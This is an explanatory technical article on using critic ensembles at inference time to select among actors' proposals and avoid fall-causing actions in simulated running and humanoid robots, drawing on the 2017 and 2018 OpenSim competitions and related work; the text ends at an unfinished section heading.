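# Critic ensembles as an inference-time veto on catastrophic actions in continuous control

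## Background: actors, critics and simulated running

A critic ensemble is a group of neural networks that each estimate how well a controlled system will fare if it takes a given action now. It is used here in continuous control, the part of machine learning in which a program sets real-valued quantities, such as joint torques or muscle signals, many times a second. Such a controller can perform well for hundreds of decisions and then ruin the run with one. Some researchers therefore keep the critics at inference time, when the trained networks operate and no longer change, and use their scores to choose among several candidate actions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first described this scheme clearly in *Learning to Run with Actor-Critic Ensemble*. They worked with a simulated skeleton running over obstacles and tried to prevent what they named the "dooming action", a command after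 which the skeleton can hardly avoid falling. The method took second place in a 2017 competition, and most of the evidence on it comes from that competition and its 2018 successor.

### Running as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a simulator computes what happens next, and a number called the reward measures how good the outcome was. The 2017 Learning to Run competition used OpenSim, a simulator that biomechanics researchers use to model muscles and bones. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018), written by the competition's organisers, describes a body of seven rigid parts: one for the pelvis, torso and head together, and three for each leg. The body moved in a vertical plane, so it could tip forwards or backwards but not sideways.

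Every 10 milliseconds the simulator sent the controller a state, a list of 41 numbers. Most were joint angles and the positions and velocities of body parts; the rest were the distance, size and height of the next obstacle. The controller returned an action, 18 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each muscle. Muscles take time to build force after a signal arrives, so each command affected the body slightly late. An episode, one run from start to finish, lasted 1000 decisions, or ten seconds, unless the runner fell first.

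Suppose the reward at each decision is the distance gained since the last one. Taken alone it is a poor guide, because a wild lunge can gain a few extra centimetres and end in a fall half a second later. Learning methods therefore work with the return, which adds up the rewards from now to the end of the episode and gives the later ones less weight:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present decision, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. A common rule of thumb is that it reaches 1/(1−γ) decisions ahead. Huang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96 and held each action for four frames, because learning was slow at the original time step. Their runner made a decision every 40 milliseconds, so the rule gives a reach of 25 decisions, or one second. A reward one second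 away is weighted at 36%, and a reward four seconds away at less than 2%. Short reaches like this are still normal. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained legged robots with a discount factor of 0.97 and a decision every 20 milliseconds, a reach of about two-thirds of a second.

A fall lowers a runner's return because the rewards stop, so no explicit penalty is needed. For a runner that earns one unit per decision with γ at 0.96, the return is 25 units if it never falls and about 8.4 if it falls after ten more decisions. But a fall four seconds away lowers the return by less than half a unit, a difference that an imperfect estimate could easily miss.

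### What a critic learns, and how it trains an actor

An actor is a network that maps the current state to an action. A critic is a network that takes a state and an action together and outputs one number, the Q-value: the return to expect after taking that action in that state and leaving every later decision to the actor. A correct critic satisfies the Bellman equation, which for an actor that always gives the same answer to the same state reads:

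Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′)) ]

Here s is the state, a the action taken there, r the reward that follows, s′ the state at the next decision, and γ the discount factor. The actor is μ, so μ(s′) is the action it would output next. E is the average over any randomness in the simulator. The score of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted score of the actor's next action.

The equation lets a critic learn from single steps, without waiting for a run to end. Each update computes the right-hand side for a recorded step using the current networks, then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. When the runner falls, there is no next state, so the right-hand side is just the last reward. Over many updates, this low value spreads to the states and actions that came before the fall. Runs that reach their time limit need different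 treatment. Sabatini and colleagues point out that treating time-outs as failures biases the critic, because it cuts off future reward when nothing has gone wrong.

A critic by itself is an awkward controller. It can score any action, but finding the best one means searching, and the search space is enormous. Even if each of the 18 muscles had only three settings, there would be about 387 million combinations to score at every decision. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by training an actor to stand in for the search. Their algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), exploits the fact that a critic is a differentiable function. For a given state and proposed action, calculus tells us how much the Q-value would rise or fall if each muscle signal were slightly stronger. The chain rule then carries that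 information back to the actor's weights, written θ:

∇J ≈ E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s) ], with a = μ(s)

J is the actor's expected return from the start of an episode. The first factor inside the brackets is the slope of the critic's score with respect to the action, and the second is the slope of the actor's output with respect to θ. Each update changes the actor slightly to raise the critic's score, whether or not that score is right. If the critic overrates some odd combination of muscle signals, the updates will move the actor towards it.

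Lillicrap and colleagues use two further techniques to keep training stable. The critic's training targets depend on its own output, so they compute those targets with slowly updated copies of both networks. Without the copies, learning was very poor in many of their tasks. They also add random noise to the actor's output during training so that the runner tries actions it would not otherwise take. The resulting critics predicted returns accurately on simple tasks and less accurately on harder ones, although the actors still performed well on the harder tasks.

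The "deterministic" in DDPG's name means that a trained actor outputs exactly one action for each state. In ordinary use, exploration noise is off and the actor runs without the critic. If the actor's action is bad, the controller has no alternative to execute.

### Why a usable critic remains after training

The average in the Bellman equation depends only on the simulator, whichever controller chose the action a. DDPG can therefore learn from steps taken by an older version of the actor, a noisy one, or a different controller. It keeps these steps in a replay buffer, a large store from which each update draws a random batch; Huang and colleagues' buffer held two million steps. Methods that can learn from such data are called off-policy. The best-known on-policy alternative is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). OpenAI's *Part 2*, a teaching chapter on kinds of reinforcement learning algorithm,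 explains that each on-policy update uses only data from the latest version of the policy, the rule by which the controller acts. On-policy methods usually learn a value function too, but its input is the state alone, without an action. It may show that the runner is in trouble, but it cannot rank two commands in the same state, as an inference-time filter must.

The replay buffer also widens the range of actions on which a critic has trained. *FLASHSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a million stored steps with a million fresh steps from the finished controller, on a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a cube. The stored steps covered a much larger region of cube positions and finger movements because they came from many earlier actors. That reason applies to other tasks too, although the comparison covers only one task and the plots show only two dimensions of it. A critic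 trained on such data has some basis for scoring an action that its own actor would not have proposed, and the basis is better when the action is closer to something in the buffer.

Off-policy work has moved on from DDPG to its descendant TD3 and to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), whose actor samples its actions at random during training. Kim and colleagues used FlashSAC, a fast version of SAC, to train a controller in simulation for a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot could walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training, compared with about three hours with PPO, and climb stairs after about four hours, compared with nearly twenty with PPO.

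Many controllers still lack a critic that could be used for a veto. Sabatini and colleagues describe PPO as the de facto standard for legged robots, and it sometimes outperforms SAC and TD3. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated bodies imitate recorded movements, PPO reached a return of about 1530 on a Unitree H1 humanoid, compared with 1260 for SAC and 1080 for TD3. All three used the same settings file, and their episodes were about the same length.

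An ensemble uses a simple rule to combine the outputs of several networks trained for the same job. Networks that start from different random weights, or learn from different data, tend to make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their outputs cancels some of the error. Huang and colleagues trained their actor-critic pairs separately and averaged the critics' scores. SAC and TD3 already train two critics in every run and use the lower of the two scores when computing targets, to guard against overestimation. Those two critics learn from the same buffer and towards the same targets, so they probably share more of their errors than critics from separate runs do. *WarpSAC* (2026) reopens the choice between one critic and two when parallel simulation makes data abundant.

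### The two competitions

Learning to Run drew 442 teams between June and November 2017. The obstacles were soft balls fixed to the ground at random heights, with gaps of two to four metres between the later ones. The state described only the next ball, so a controller could not plan its steps two obstacles ahead. Training courses had three balls and the final course had ten, in positions that no team had seen. The organisers also weakened the psoas, a muscle that swings the leg forward, by amounts that varied between runs. A run ended if the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres, which counted as a fall.

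The score was the distance the pelvis travelled, minus a penalty for straining the ligaments. An early mistake made that penalty smaller than the organisers intended, so the scores can be read as metres. The best score was 45.97, and the organisers' baseline reached about 20. A runner moving at four metres a second that tripped after three seconds would score 12 instead of 40, so a fast controller that fell in a quarter of its runs had a substantially lower average. In the final stage, the organisers averaged each team's score over ten simulations.

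OpenSim was slow, and Kidziński and colleagues think this may be why six of the nine top teams that reported their methods built on DDPG, which can reuse old data. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (Wang, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated sprinter with 136 muscles that covers 100 metres in about ten seconds. The Stanford group, which includes two of the 2017 organisers, trained it with a variant of TD3. In their comparison, both TD3 and SAC did better than PPO.

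The 2018 competition, AI for Prosthetics, changed both the body and the goal. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that moves in three dimensions and has a prosthesis in place of its right shin and foot. The model had 19 muscles, and its state had grown to 406 numbers. In the final round it had to follow a commanded velocity that started at 1.25 metres a second and changed about three times during the run, in both speed and direction. The winning team found that its early controllers were most likely to fall when the commanded velocity changed. Many teams used some form of ensemble, for instance by combining controllers from different stages of training.

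The agent earned 10 points at each of the 1000 steps, minus the squared error in velocity and a small penalty for muscle effort. The episode ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.6 metres, so staying upright affected the score far more than following the command precisely. The winner averaged 9981 out of a possible 10,000 over ten trials, and the tenth-placed team averaged 9809. One fall halfway through one trial would have lowered a team's average by about 500 points, nearly three times the gap between first place and tenth.

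## Actions that make a fall unavoidable

In the dooming actions that Huang and colleagues saw, the skeleton tripped on an obstacle at speed, its limbs swung widely, and it fell a few frames later. Judging whether a veto on such actions can work requires a more precise definition, because a clumsy step, a long jump and a fatal trip can all look alarming, but only some of them end in a fall.

### Failed, doomed or merely worse off

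Viability theory, a branch of control theory, deals with systems that must stay within limits indefinitely. It starts from a set of failure states, which the designer chooses, such as the low pelvis that counted as a fall in Learning to Run. A doomed state has not failed yet, but every possible sequence of actions from it ends in failure. The remaining states form the viability kernel, and from each of them at least one policy avoids failure for ever. A dooming action takes the system out of the kernel. Write K for the kernel and T(s, a) for the state that follows action a in state s. Then, in a system without randomness:

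a is dooming in s if s is in K and T(s, a) is not

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the critical set as all pairs of state and action in which the action makes a previously avoidable failure unavoidable. A pair is not in the set if failure was already certain in that state, however bad the action looks.

A toy spaceship in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, by Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), shows the difference between an action that dooms a system and one that is only irreversible. The ship hovers above the ground, where gravity is stronger lower down, and at each step it can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or fall. State 5 is a crash. State 4 is doomed because no thruster setting can prevent the crash from there. In state 3, one of the three actions keeps the ship where it is, and the other two doom it. No action takes it back up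 to state 1 or 2. Moving down to state 3 is therefore irreversible but harmless, since the ship can hover there forever. A method such as Leave No Trace, which checks whether the system can still return to its starting state, would reject that move if the ship had started in state 1 or 2.

Actions that only reduce reward are more common than actions that cause a fall or make one unavoidable. A runner that shortens its stride to clear a ball loses a little distance but stays in the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid falling, so vetoing the short stride would be a mistake.

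Heim and colleagues also count how many actions keep a state viable, which for state 3 is one. When commands are continuous, the count becomes a volume. A state can be viable even if only a small part of the 18-dimensional action space avoids the fall. If none of the ensemble's actors proposes an action from that part, every candidate makes a fall unavoidable, and the critics' veto cannot prevent it.

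Real tasks don't fit the definition exactly. In stochastic tasks, few states make failure either certain or impossible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) suggests calling an action p-irrecoverable if the probability of failure is at least p even under the best behaviour afterwards. Competition runs also end after ten seconds. A dive in the last tenth of a second may make a fall certain, but if the run ends before the pelvis is too low, the dive gains distance without penalty.

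### Trips, jumps and slow losses of balance

When a runner trips over an obstacle, the action that made a fall unavoidable may have come before the contact. Muscles respond late, so when the toe is a few centimetres from the obstacle, perhaps no command can lift it clear. If the runner cannot recover from the stumble, the fall became unavoidable with the command that put the foot on that path. If the runner can still get its other foot forward in time, the fall is avoidable despite the trip. In *The Boundaries of Walking Stability* (2018), Zaytsev, Wolfslag and Ruina computed this boundary for two very simple models of a walker. They found every combination of state and next-step action from which the model could still avoid a fall, given the best choices later on. *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (2017) argues that if a walking robot can still avoid a fall, its controller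 can keep it that way by choosing only the place and time of the next step. Such calculations need an accurate model and scale poorly to complicated bodies, so for a skeleton with 18 muscles, a critic's score is a practical substitute.

Once the feet leave the ground in a jump, the body's centre of mass follows a fixed path. The limbs can still move to prepare the landing, but if no arrangement of them makes it survivable, the take-off was the action that made the fall unavoidable. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) uses an even simpler case, a robot that drives along a shelf. Once it crosses the edge, it falls at a fixed speed whatever its motors do, so only the decision at the edge matters. Similar delays between mistake and disaster occur in the video game CoinRun. Leaving the ground is usually harmless, however. A runner does it at every stride and cannot reverse it,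 but lands on the other foot.

The definition is hardest to apply to a slow loss of balance, because each command moves the body only slightly further from upright and no single one stands out. It still identifies the last command before the kernel's edge, but the earlier ones used up the margin. A common model of walking, which treats the body as a weight balanced on a leg, contains states from which an unavoidable fall takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the model. They cite computations, and observations of robots and people, suggesting that a walker that can avoid falling can come to a stop within two steps. If so, an unavoidable fall soon becomes apparent, although that may still take longer than the one second that Huang and colleagues' critics effectively looked ahead.

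### How a fall shows up in a reward critic

Nobody labels doomed states for an ordinary critic, so they show up only as lost reward. For the runner that earns 1 unit per decision at a discount factor of 0.96, never falling is worth 25 units. If it falls after n more decisions, its return is

25 × (1 − 0.96ⁿ)

and the shortfall, 25 × 0.96ⁿ, is the only warning in the critic's score. At 40 milliseconds per decision, the warning fades quickly:

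| Decisions until the fall | Time | Return | Shortfall against never falling | Reward per decision at which falling scores as well as running on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 4.6 | 20.4 | 5.42 |
| 25 | 1 s | 16.0 | 9.0 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2 s | 21.8 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 4 s | 24.6 | 0.4 | 1.02 |

A runner that falls within a fifth of a second loses over 80% of its return, a drop that even a crude critic should detect. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, whose tripped runner fell within a few frames. Their critic usually gave low scores to actions that made a fall unavoidable, though they do not report how often it failed to. When the fall comes after two seconds, the loss is only about 3 units out of 25, small enough for ordinary estimation error to hide.

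The last column shows a problem that better training would not fix. Suppose an action makes the runner go 15% faster for two seconds and then fall. Its discounted return is about 25.02, slightly more than the 25 for running on at the normal pace, so a perfectly accurate critic would rate the action higher. But the action would lower the competition score. A runner doing four metres a second with five seconds left would gain 1.2 metres from the extra speed and lose 12 by falling.

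A low score also assumes that the critic's own actor will choose every later action. A state is doomed only if no policy could prevent a fall, so a runner that would fall under that actor might stay upright under another.

The low scores have to come from experience, so a learner must spend some time in states it should avoid. In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018), nine of ten training trials succeeded when they could start from doomed states as well as viable ones, compared with three of ten when every start was viable.

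### Penalties for falling

A designer can strengthen the warning by subtracting a penalty when the runner falls. Thomas and colleagues work out how large a penalty is sure to be enough by comparing two extremes. Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, a doomed system always fails within H decisions, and a failed system receives −C at every decision from then on. At best, a dooming action leads to H decisions at the maximum reward, followed by the penalty. At worst, a safe action leads to the minimum reward for ever. The safe action scores higher in every case if

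C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For the runner, let rewards range from 0 to 1. A penalty of C at every later decision is then equivalent to a single penalty of 25C at the moment of the fall. If doomed runners always fall within one second, a single penalty of about 44 units is enough. The figure rises to about 167 if they can take two seconds and about 1,460 if they can take four. These are worst-case figures because they assume that the safe runner might earn nothing. Still, the required penalty grows exponentially with the time before the fall, so short-sighted critics need very large penalties for slow disasters.

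Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. If a system that can no longer avoid failure always fails within some fixed time, then some finite penalty ensures that every optimal policy avoids failure wherever avoidance is possible. Any larger penalty also works and leaves the values of safe states unchanged, because an optimal policy that starts in a safe state never incurs the penalty.

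Their result also matters for a veto with a fixed threshold, which requires more of the critic than selection does. For selection, the critic only has to rank the candidates correctly within one state. For the veto, the worst safe action in any state must score higher than the best dooming action in any state. An ordinary running reward does not guarantee this. A slow but stable runner that earns half a unit per decision has a return of 12.5, while a fast runner two seconds from an unavoidable fall has 21.8. Any threshold that rejects the fast runner's action also rejects the slow one's. With a large enough penalty, a single threshold separates safe from dooming actions in every state. One of Massiani and colleagues' examples is a simulated satellite that earned 1 unit per decision near its target distance. With a penalty of 1, some doomed states still had higher values than some safe ones.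 Separating them everywhere took a penalty of 111.

The proof assumes exact values and a deterministic system. It does not carry over to neural networks, where the values of doomed and safe states are not independent. The paper does not settle whether a finite penalty is enough in that case.

In practice, penalties have tended to produce overly cautious runners. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from eight of the 2017 teams. The sixth-placed team, deepsense.ai, tried an explicit penalty for falling over. Their "ultra-cautious" runner finished every episode, but its average speed dropped sharply, though they give no figures. Another team rewarded its skeleton with 0.01 points for every step it survived. With one of the training methods they tried, the skeleton learned to stand still for all 1000 steps, which earned it 10 points.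 Anton Pechenko's runner became sturdier without any penalty, through a second phase of training with a different optimiser, but its score also fell, from about 37 metres to 26.

According to the theorem, a sufficient penalty should leave the fastest safe way of running untouched, but deepsense.ai's runner slowed down. One likely reason is noise during training. The team used PPO, whose actor tries random variations on its actions while it learns. With these variations, a gait close to the edge of the kernel causes falls during training even if the finished controller could execute it safely, so the penalty pushes the runner away from that gait. The random obstacles may also have contributed, since Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance where no policy can rule out failure. In their 2025 experiments, they trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 and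 varied how strongly the training favoured random actions. With more randomness, the hopper withstood more disturbance afterwards but moved more slowly, and some training runs ended with a hopper that stood still.

The practical reason to filter actions at inference time is that a filter leaves the fast actors unchanged and affects the runner's movement only where their proposals differ. A penalty in training changes how the runner moves everywhere, including on open ground.

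### Once the fall is certain

Once a fall is unavoidable, a veto has no safe action to let through. Selection will still pick the candidate with the highest score, which may well be the one that throws the body furthest forward if the critic was trained on distance. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real humanoid weighing 30 to 80 kilograms, the landing can determine whether sensors or hands need replacing.

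Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built SafeFall to handle that last half-second on the Unitree G1 humanoid. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each reading to the next, checks 50 times a second whether a fall has become unavoidable. Its inputs are the tilt and rotation of the body and the positions and speeds of the joints. The normal walking controller stays in charge until the network detects such a fall. A second policy then takes over and tries to land with as little damage as possible.

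When balance is lost slowly, nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall, which makes it hard to label a fall predictor's training data. Meng and colleagues avoided having to choose that moment by leaving the ambiguous period out of training. They simulated 81,920 walks disturbed by pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise and delays. For each fall, they labelled the first two-thirds of the time up to impact as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling, and excluded the time between. With the last 0.2 seconds labelled as falling, the network wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states and gave 0.41 seconds' warning on average. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds raised the warning to 0.70 seconds and false alarms to 0.16%. Labelling everything after the two-thirds mark as falling raised the warning to 1.22 seconds, but false alarms reached 4.1%.

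A false-alarm rate of 0.06% per state would mean almost two false alarms a minute at 50 checks a second, if they were spread evenly. Ordinary walking should produce fewer, because the test walks included deliberate disturbances, and controlled push tests on the real robot produced none. Each false alarm would send a healthy robot to the floor, so a predictor of this kind needs far higher confidence than a filter that only swaps one running action for another.

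Meng and colleagues trained the landing policy in simulation with penalties for impact forces and overloaded joints. An impact on the head or hands counted 1000 times as much as one on the shins or shoulders. With the trained policy, the robot pulls in its legs so that its lower body lands first, and turns its wrists to keep its hands clear of the ground. Over more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 68% lower than when the walking controller kept running, and the share of falls in which the head or hands hit something dropped from 99% to 0.7%. The walking controller is a weak baseline, though. Compared with letting the joints go soft, the policy reduced contact force by 59%, and on the real robot it reduced peak impulse by 22%.

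SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although falls on stairs and off ledges often do the worst damage. The landing policy also worked with a walking controller it had not trained with, but the predictor needed retraining because a different gait changes what the start of a fall looks like. Like SafeFall, *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the robot search for ways of falling that suit its rigid body, since human falling techniques rely on soft tissue that absorbs the blow and heals.

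## How several actors propose and several critics choose

Users normally discard a critic after training, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. Huang and colleagues kept theirs running and found that it gave most dooming actions low scores. Because plain DDPG offered no other action to execute, they added actors to propose alternatives.

### The algorithm

Training stays as it was. Huang and colleagues ran standard DDPG several times and kept the actor and the critic from each run. With K such pairs, every decision takes five steps:

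1. All K actors receive the current state s.
2. Each actor outputs one action. These K actions form the candidate set.
3. Every critic scores every candidate, including those from actors it did not train with.
4. The controller averages the K scores of each candidate.
5. It executes the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, with μ₁ to μ_K for the actors and Q₁ to Q_K for the critics:

a* = argmax (1/K) Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a), over all a in {μ₁(s), …, μ_K(s)}

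"Argmax" means the action for which the expression is largest. Nothing here is random, so the same state always leads to the same action.

The table below shows one decision in which three critics score the actions proposed by three actors. The scores are invented and use the scale of the earlier example, where running forever is worth 25 units and falling after ten more decisions is worth 8.4. Candidate A is a dooming action.

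| Candidate | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full stride, toe catches the ball | 9.1 | 25.6 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| B: high knee, foot clears the ball | 23.2 | 21.4 | 24.4 | 23.0 |
| C: short stride, foot lands before the ball | 20.5 | 22.1 | 20.4 | 21.0 |

A controller with only the first actor would have executed A and fallen. One with three actors but only critic 2 would also have chosen A, because critic 2 scores A far too high. B has the higher average score across the critics, so the full controller chose B. Critic 2 would have had to score A above 52.6, more than twice the value of a perfect run, to reverse that decision.

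Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* that adding other policies to an actor cannot make it worse if the agent always executes the proposal with the highest Q-value under the original actor's true Q-function. This holds however poor the added policies are, because the original actor's proposal is always among the candidates. The guarantee does not extend to learned critics, because each extra candidate is another action they might overrate.

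With K actor-critic pairs, each decision takes K actor evaluations and K² critic evaluations. Ten pairs therefore need 110 evaluations, while plain DDPG needs one. However, each critic can score all the candidates in a single batch, so the controller makes only 20 network calls. The extra computation hardly mattered in the competitions because the simulator was so slow. Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth in 2018, reported in the collection of solutions by Kidziński and colleagues that one simulated step could take from a tenth of a second to 20 minutes.

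Comparing more candidates can add little delay, even for a robot that has to decide in real time. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, timed a related scheme on a simulated task in which a robot moves two cubes. Going from one candidate to 32 multiplied the arithmetic by about 40 but raised the median time per decision only from 0.33 to 0.44 milliseconds, because the hardware processed the candidates in parallel. However, all their candidates came from one network, whereas K separate actor-critic pairs need K times the memory. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method*, train many actors and critics together but keep only the best actor for use, to save time and memory. The finished controller therefore makes only one proposal per state,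 as in DDPG.

### Selection and veto

Huang and colleagues built a method for selecting among actions, not a veto on those that would doom the runner. Candidate A lost because B was available and scored higher. If all three candidates in some other state would doom the runner, and their average scores were 9.0, 8.2 and 7.7, the controller would still execute the first because the rule only compares scores and picks the highest.

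A strict veto needs a threshold. If the controller rejects every candidate that scores below 15, it rejects A in the table and keeps B and C. In the second state it rejects all three and must execute a fallback action instead. Huang and colleagues' controller had no fallback action, and a good one is hard to find for a runner in mid-stride. Relaxing all 18 muscles, the nearest thing to doing nothing, would make the skeleton fall.

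Lin and colleagues point out that selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it would work as before if every critic overestimated every action by 10 units. But the threshold of 15 would then let through a dooming action whose score had risen from 9 to 19.

Some scoring rules cannot support a veto because they measure each candidate against the others. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses actions for controllers that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Part of its score reflects how common an action is in those recordings, measured in standard deviations above or below the average of the current candidates. This gives the term a stable meaning for ranking candidates. But if every candidate is very unlike the recordings, the least unusual one still scores above average, so this part of the score doesn't show that the whole set is bad.

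When at least one candidate is safe and the critics score it well, selection and a veto with a well-placed threshold both prevent the catastrophic action. If every candidate is bad, selection cannot save the runner, but a veto with a good fallback still could. The competition results are evidence about selection.

### Separate runs and checkpoints

The critics can choose only among the actions that the actors propose. Huang and colleagues filled the candidate set using actors from separate training runs. This helps because a DDPG actor learns by adjusting its action in the direction that raises the critic's score, so it can settle on an action that scores higher than similar actions but lower than a very different one. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) describes finding only locally optimal actions as a standard drawback of actors that learn by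 following a gradient.

Jain and colleagues studied the problem on simple simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, modified so that certain ranges of action are unsafe. These ranges split the value landscape into separate peaks, and on a restricted pendulum an actor trained with TD3 settled on one of the lower peaks. A runner approaching a ball may well face a similar landscape, with one peak for stepping over the ball, another for stepping short of it, and a trip in between. Actors from separate runs start with different random weights and learn from different falls, so they have a fair chance of settling on different peaks.

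Using checkpoints, copies of one actor saved at different stages of a single training run, would take less compute. Huang and colleagues tried both checkpoints and actors trained with different settings, and found that the latter worked better, though they give no figures. This is probably because each checkpoint develops from the one before through small updates, using mostly the same data. If an early copy is stuck at a poor local optimum, later copies probably are too, and a ball that trips one of them would trip the others. Changing a setting such as the discount factor is a bigger change than using different starting weights, because it alters the objective the actor is trained to maximize.

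Checkpoints are not always so alike. *SEERL* (2020) disturbs a network at regular intervals during one run and saves a policy each time. The saved policies differed enough to make a useful ensemble. A set of more diverse policies did worse, because they overlapped so little that methods such as majority voting could not find a good action. Voting needs several policies to agree, whereas a critic can pick out a good action that only one actor proposed, so this result is a limited objection to Huang and colleagues.

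Jolly Roger, the team that came third in 2018, used both sources. It trained several copies of its algorithm at once with different settings, tested the saved checkpoints on 64 random courses, and kept the best. It credits Huang and colleagues for its method of choosing actions, in which each actor proposed an action, all the critics scored every proposal, and the agent executed the one with the highest average score. Unlike theirs, its training runs shared a replay buffer, so the critics had more data in common. In two situations, fixed rules rather than critics switched control to specialised models. One model controlled the first 50 steps, when the body had to accelerate from rest, and another took over whenever the commanded sideways speed exceeded one metre a second.

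### Heads on a shared network

Training ten complete pairs is expensive. Zhuobin Zheng, Chun Yuan and Zhihui Lin avoided much of the cost in Double Bootstrapped DDPG, one of the 2017 solutions that Kidziński and colleagues collected. Its actor is a single network whose first layers form a common body. The body then branches into K heads, small networks that each output an action. The critic has the same layout, with K heads that each output a score. For every state the critic therefore produces a K × K table of Q-values, and the controller executes the candidate with the highest total:

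a* = argmax Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a), over all a in {μ₁(s), …, μ_K(s)}

A total and an average always pick the same candidate, so this is Huang and colleagues' rule on a cheaper network.

Extra heads help only if they learn different things. Zheng's team started them from different random weights and attached a random list of ones and zeros to every step in the replay buffer. A head ignored any step where its entry in the list was zero. This is the "bootstrapping" in the name, after a statistical technique that draws many overlapping samples from one set of data. In each episode only one randomly chosen pair of heads learned, but the whole ensemble chose the actions, both during and after training. Of the versions the team compared, the one with ten heads earned the most reward.

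Zheng, Yuan and colleagues developed the design further in *Self-Adaptive Double Bootstrapped DDPG* (2018). They argue that a shared body keeps most of the benefit of separate models with far fewer parameters and much less computation. They also found that some critic heads were much worse than others, which made performance swing early in training, so they added a small network that weights each head's score. Weighting cannot correct errors in the shared body, however. If the body fails to encode how close the next ball is, every head lacks that information.

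Shared layers also appear in an algorithm that is easily confused with Huang and colleagues' because it has the same acronym. The method of Zhang, Chen and Yao (2019), in *ACE*, is an "actor ensemble" with five actors and a single critic, all trained together. What sets it apart is a tree search. For each candidate, a learned model predicts the reward and an internal summary of the next state. All five actors then propose again from that predicted state, and the candidate's score becomes

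predicted reward + γ × (highest Q-value among the five new proposals)

Looking one step ahead means scoring 25 second-step actions for every decision. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks. Without the search, the five actors beat plain DDPG on six tasks, lost on three and tied on three. Adding the search improved results on nine. Much of the method's gain therefore comes from the search, which Huang and colleagues did not have. The method also uses only one critic, so it offers no evidence about averaging several. One finding does apply to other designs with shared layers. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, five actors did better than ten. Zhang and colleagues suspect that when there are many actors, they dominate the training of the shared layer, which harms the critic.

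### Mixtures of proposed actions

A controller can create more candidates by combining the actors' proposals. The Jolly Roger team scored various linear combinations of its actors' outputs alongside the originals and reports a slight improvement. The extra candidates added almost no overhead because the critics scored everything in one pass. All the team's final refinements together, including the ensemble itself and the specialised models, added 11 points to a score of more than 9900.

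Ljungström, who competed under the name Mattias, trained eight actor-critic pairs and added averages of two and three actors' proposals to the candidate actions. If he used every possible combination of two and three, the eight actors yielded 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 candidates, and the eight critics had to produce 736 scores per decision. He first used an ensemble to make better use of his computer. Simulation had been taking more than 95% of the time, so he trained several pairs on the same experience while the simulators ran.

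All eight of Ljungström's actor-critic pairs drew on one replay memory of four million steps, but each had its own discount factor. His trials favoured values between 0.96 and 0.976. Even this small difference changes how strongly a critic's score reflects a coming fall. The runner made a decision every 20 milliseconds in training, so a fall one second away was 50 decisions away. For a runner that earns one unit per decision, such a fall lowers the return by 3.2 units out of 25 at a discount factor of 0.96, and by 12.4 out of 41.7 at 0.976. In a plain average of two such critics, the one with the higher discount factor would account for about four-fifths of the drop in score. Ljungström also moved each actor on to the next critic at regular intervals during training, so no actor spent the whole run learning to exploit a single critic's errors.

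Mixing good actions can produce a bad one. If one actor proposes stepping over the ball and another proposes stepping short of it, the average may put the foot on the ball. Wang and colleagues describe the same fault in controllers that fit a single bell curve to data with several separate good actions. The centre of the curve can fall on an "in-between" action that the data hardly support. In Jolly Roger's and Ljungström's designs, the critics score each mixture before the controller can execute it, so a bad mixture does harm only if the critics overrate it. The sixth-placed team of 2018, jbr, averaged the outputs of four networks and executed the result without such a check.

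Averages also add less variety than you might expect from how many there are. If every actor sets a certain muscle between 0.6 and 0.9, every average of their actions falls in that range too, so all 92 candidates are wrong when the runner needs that muscle at 0.2.

### Repeated samples from one policy

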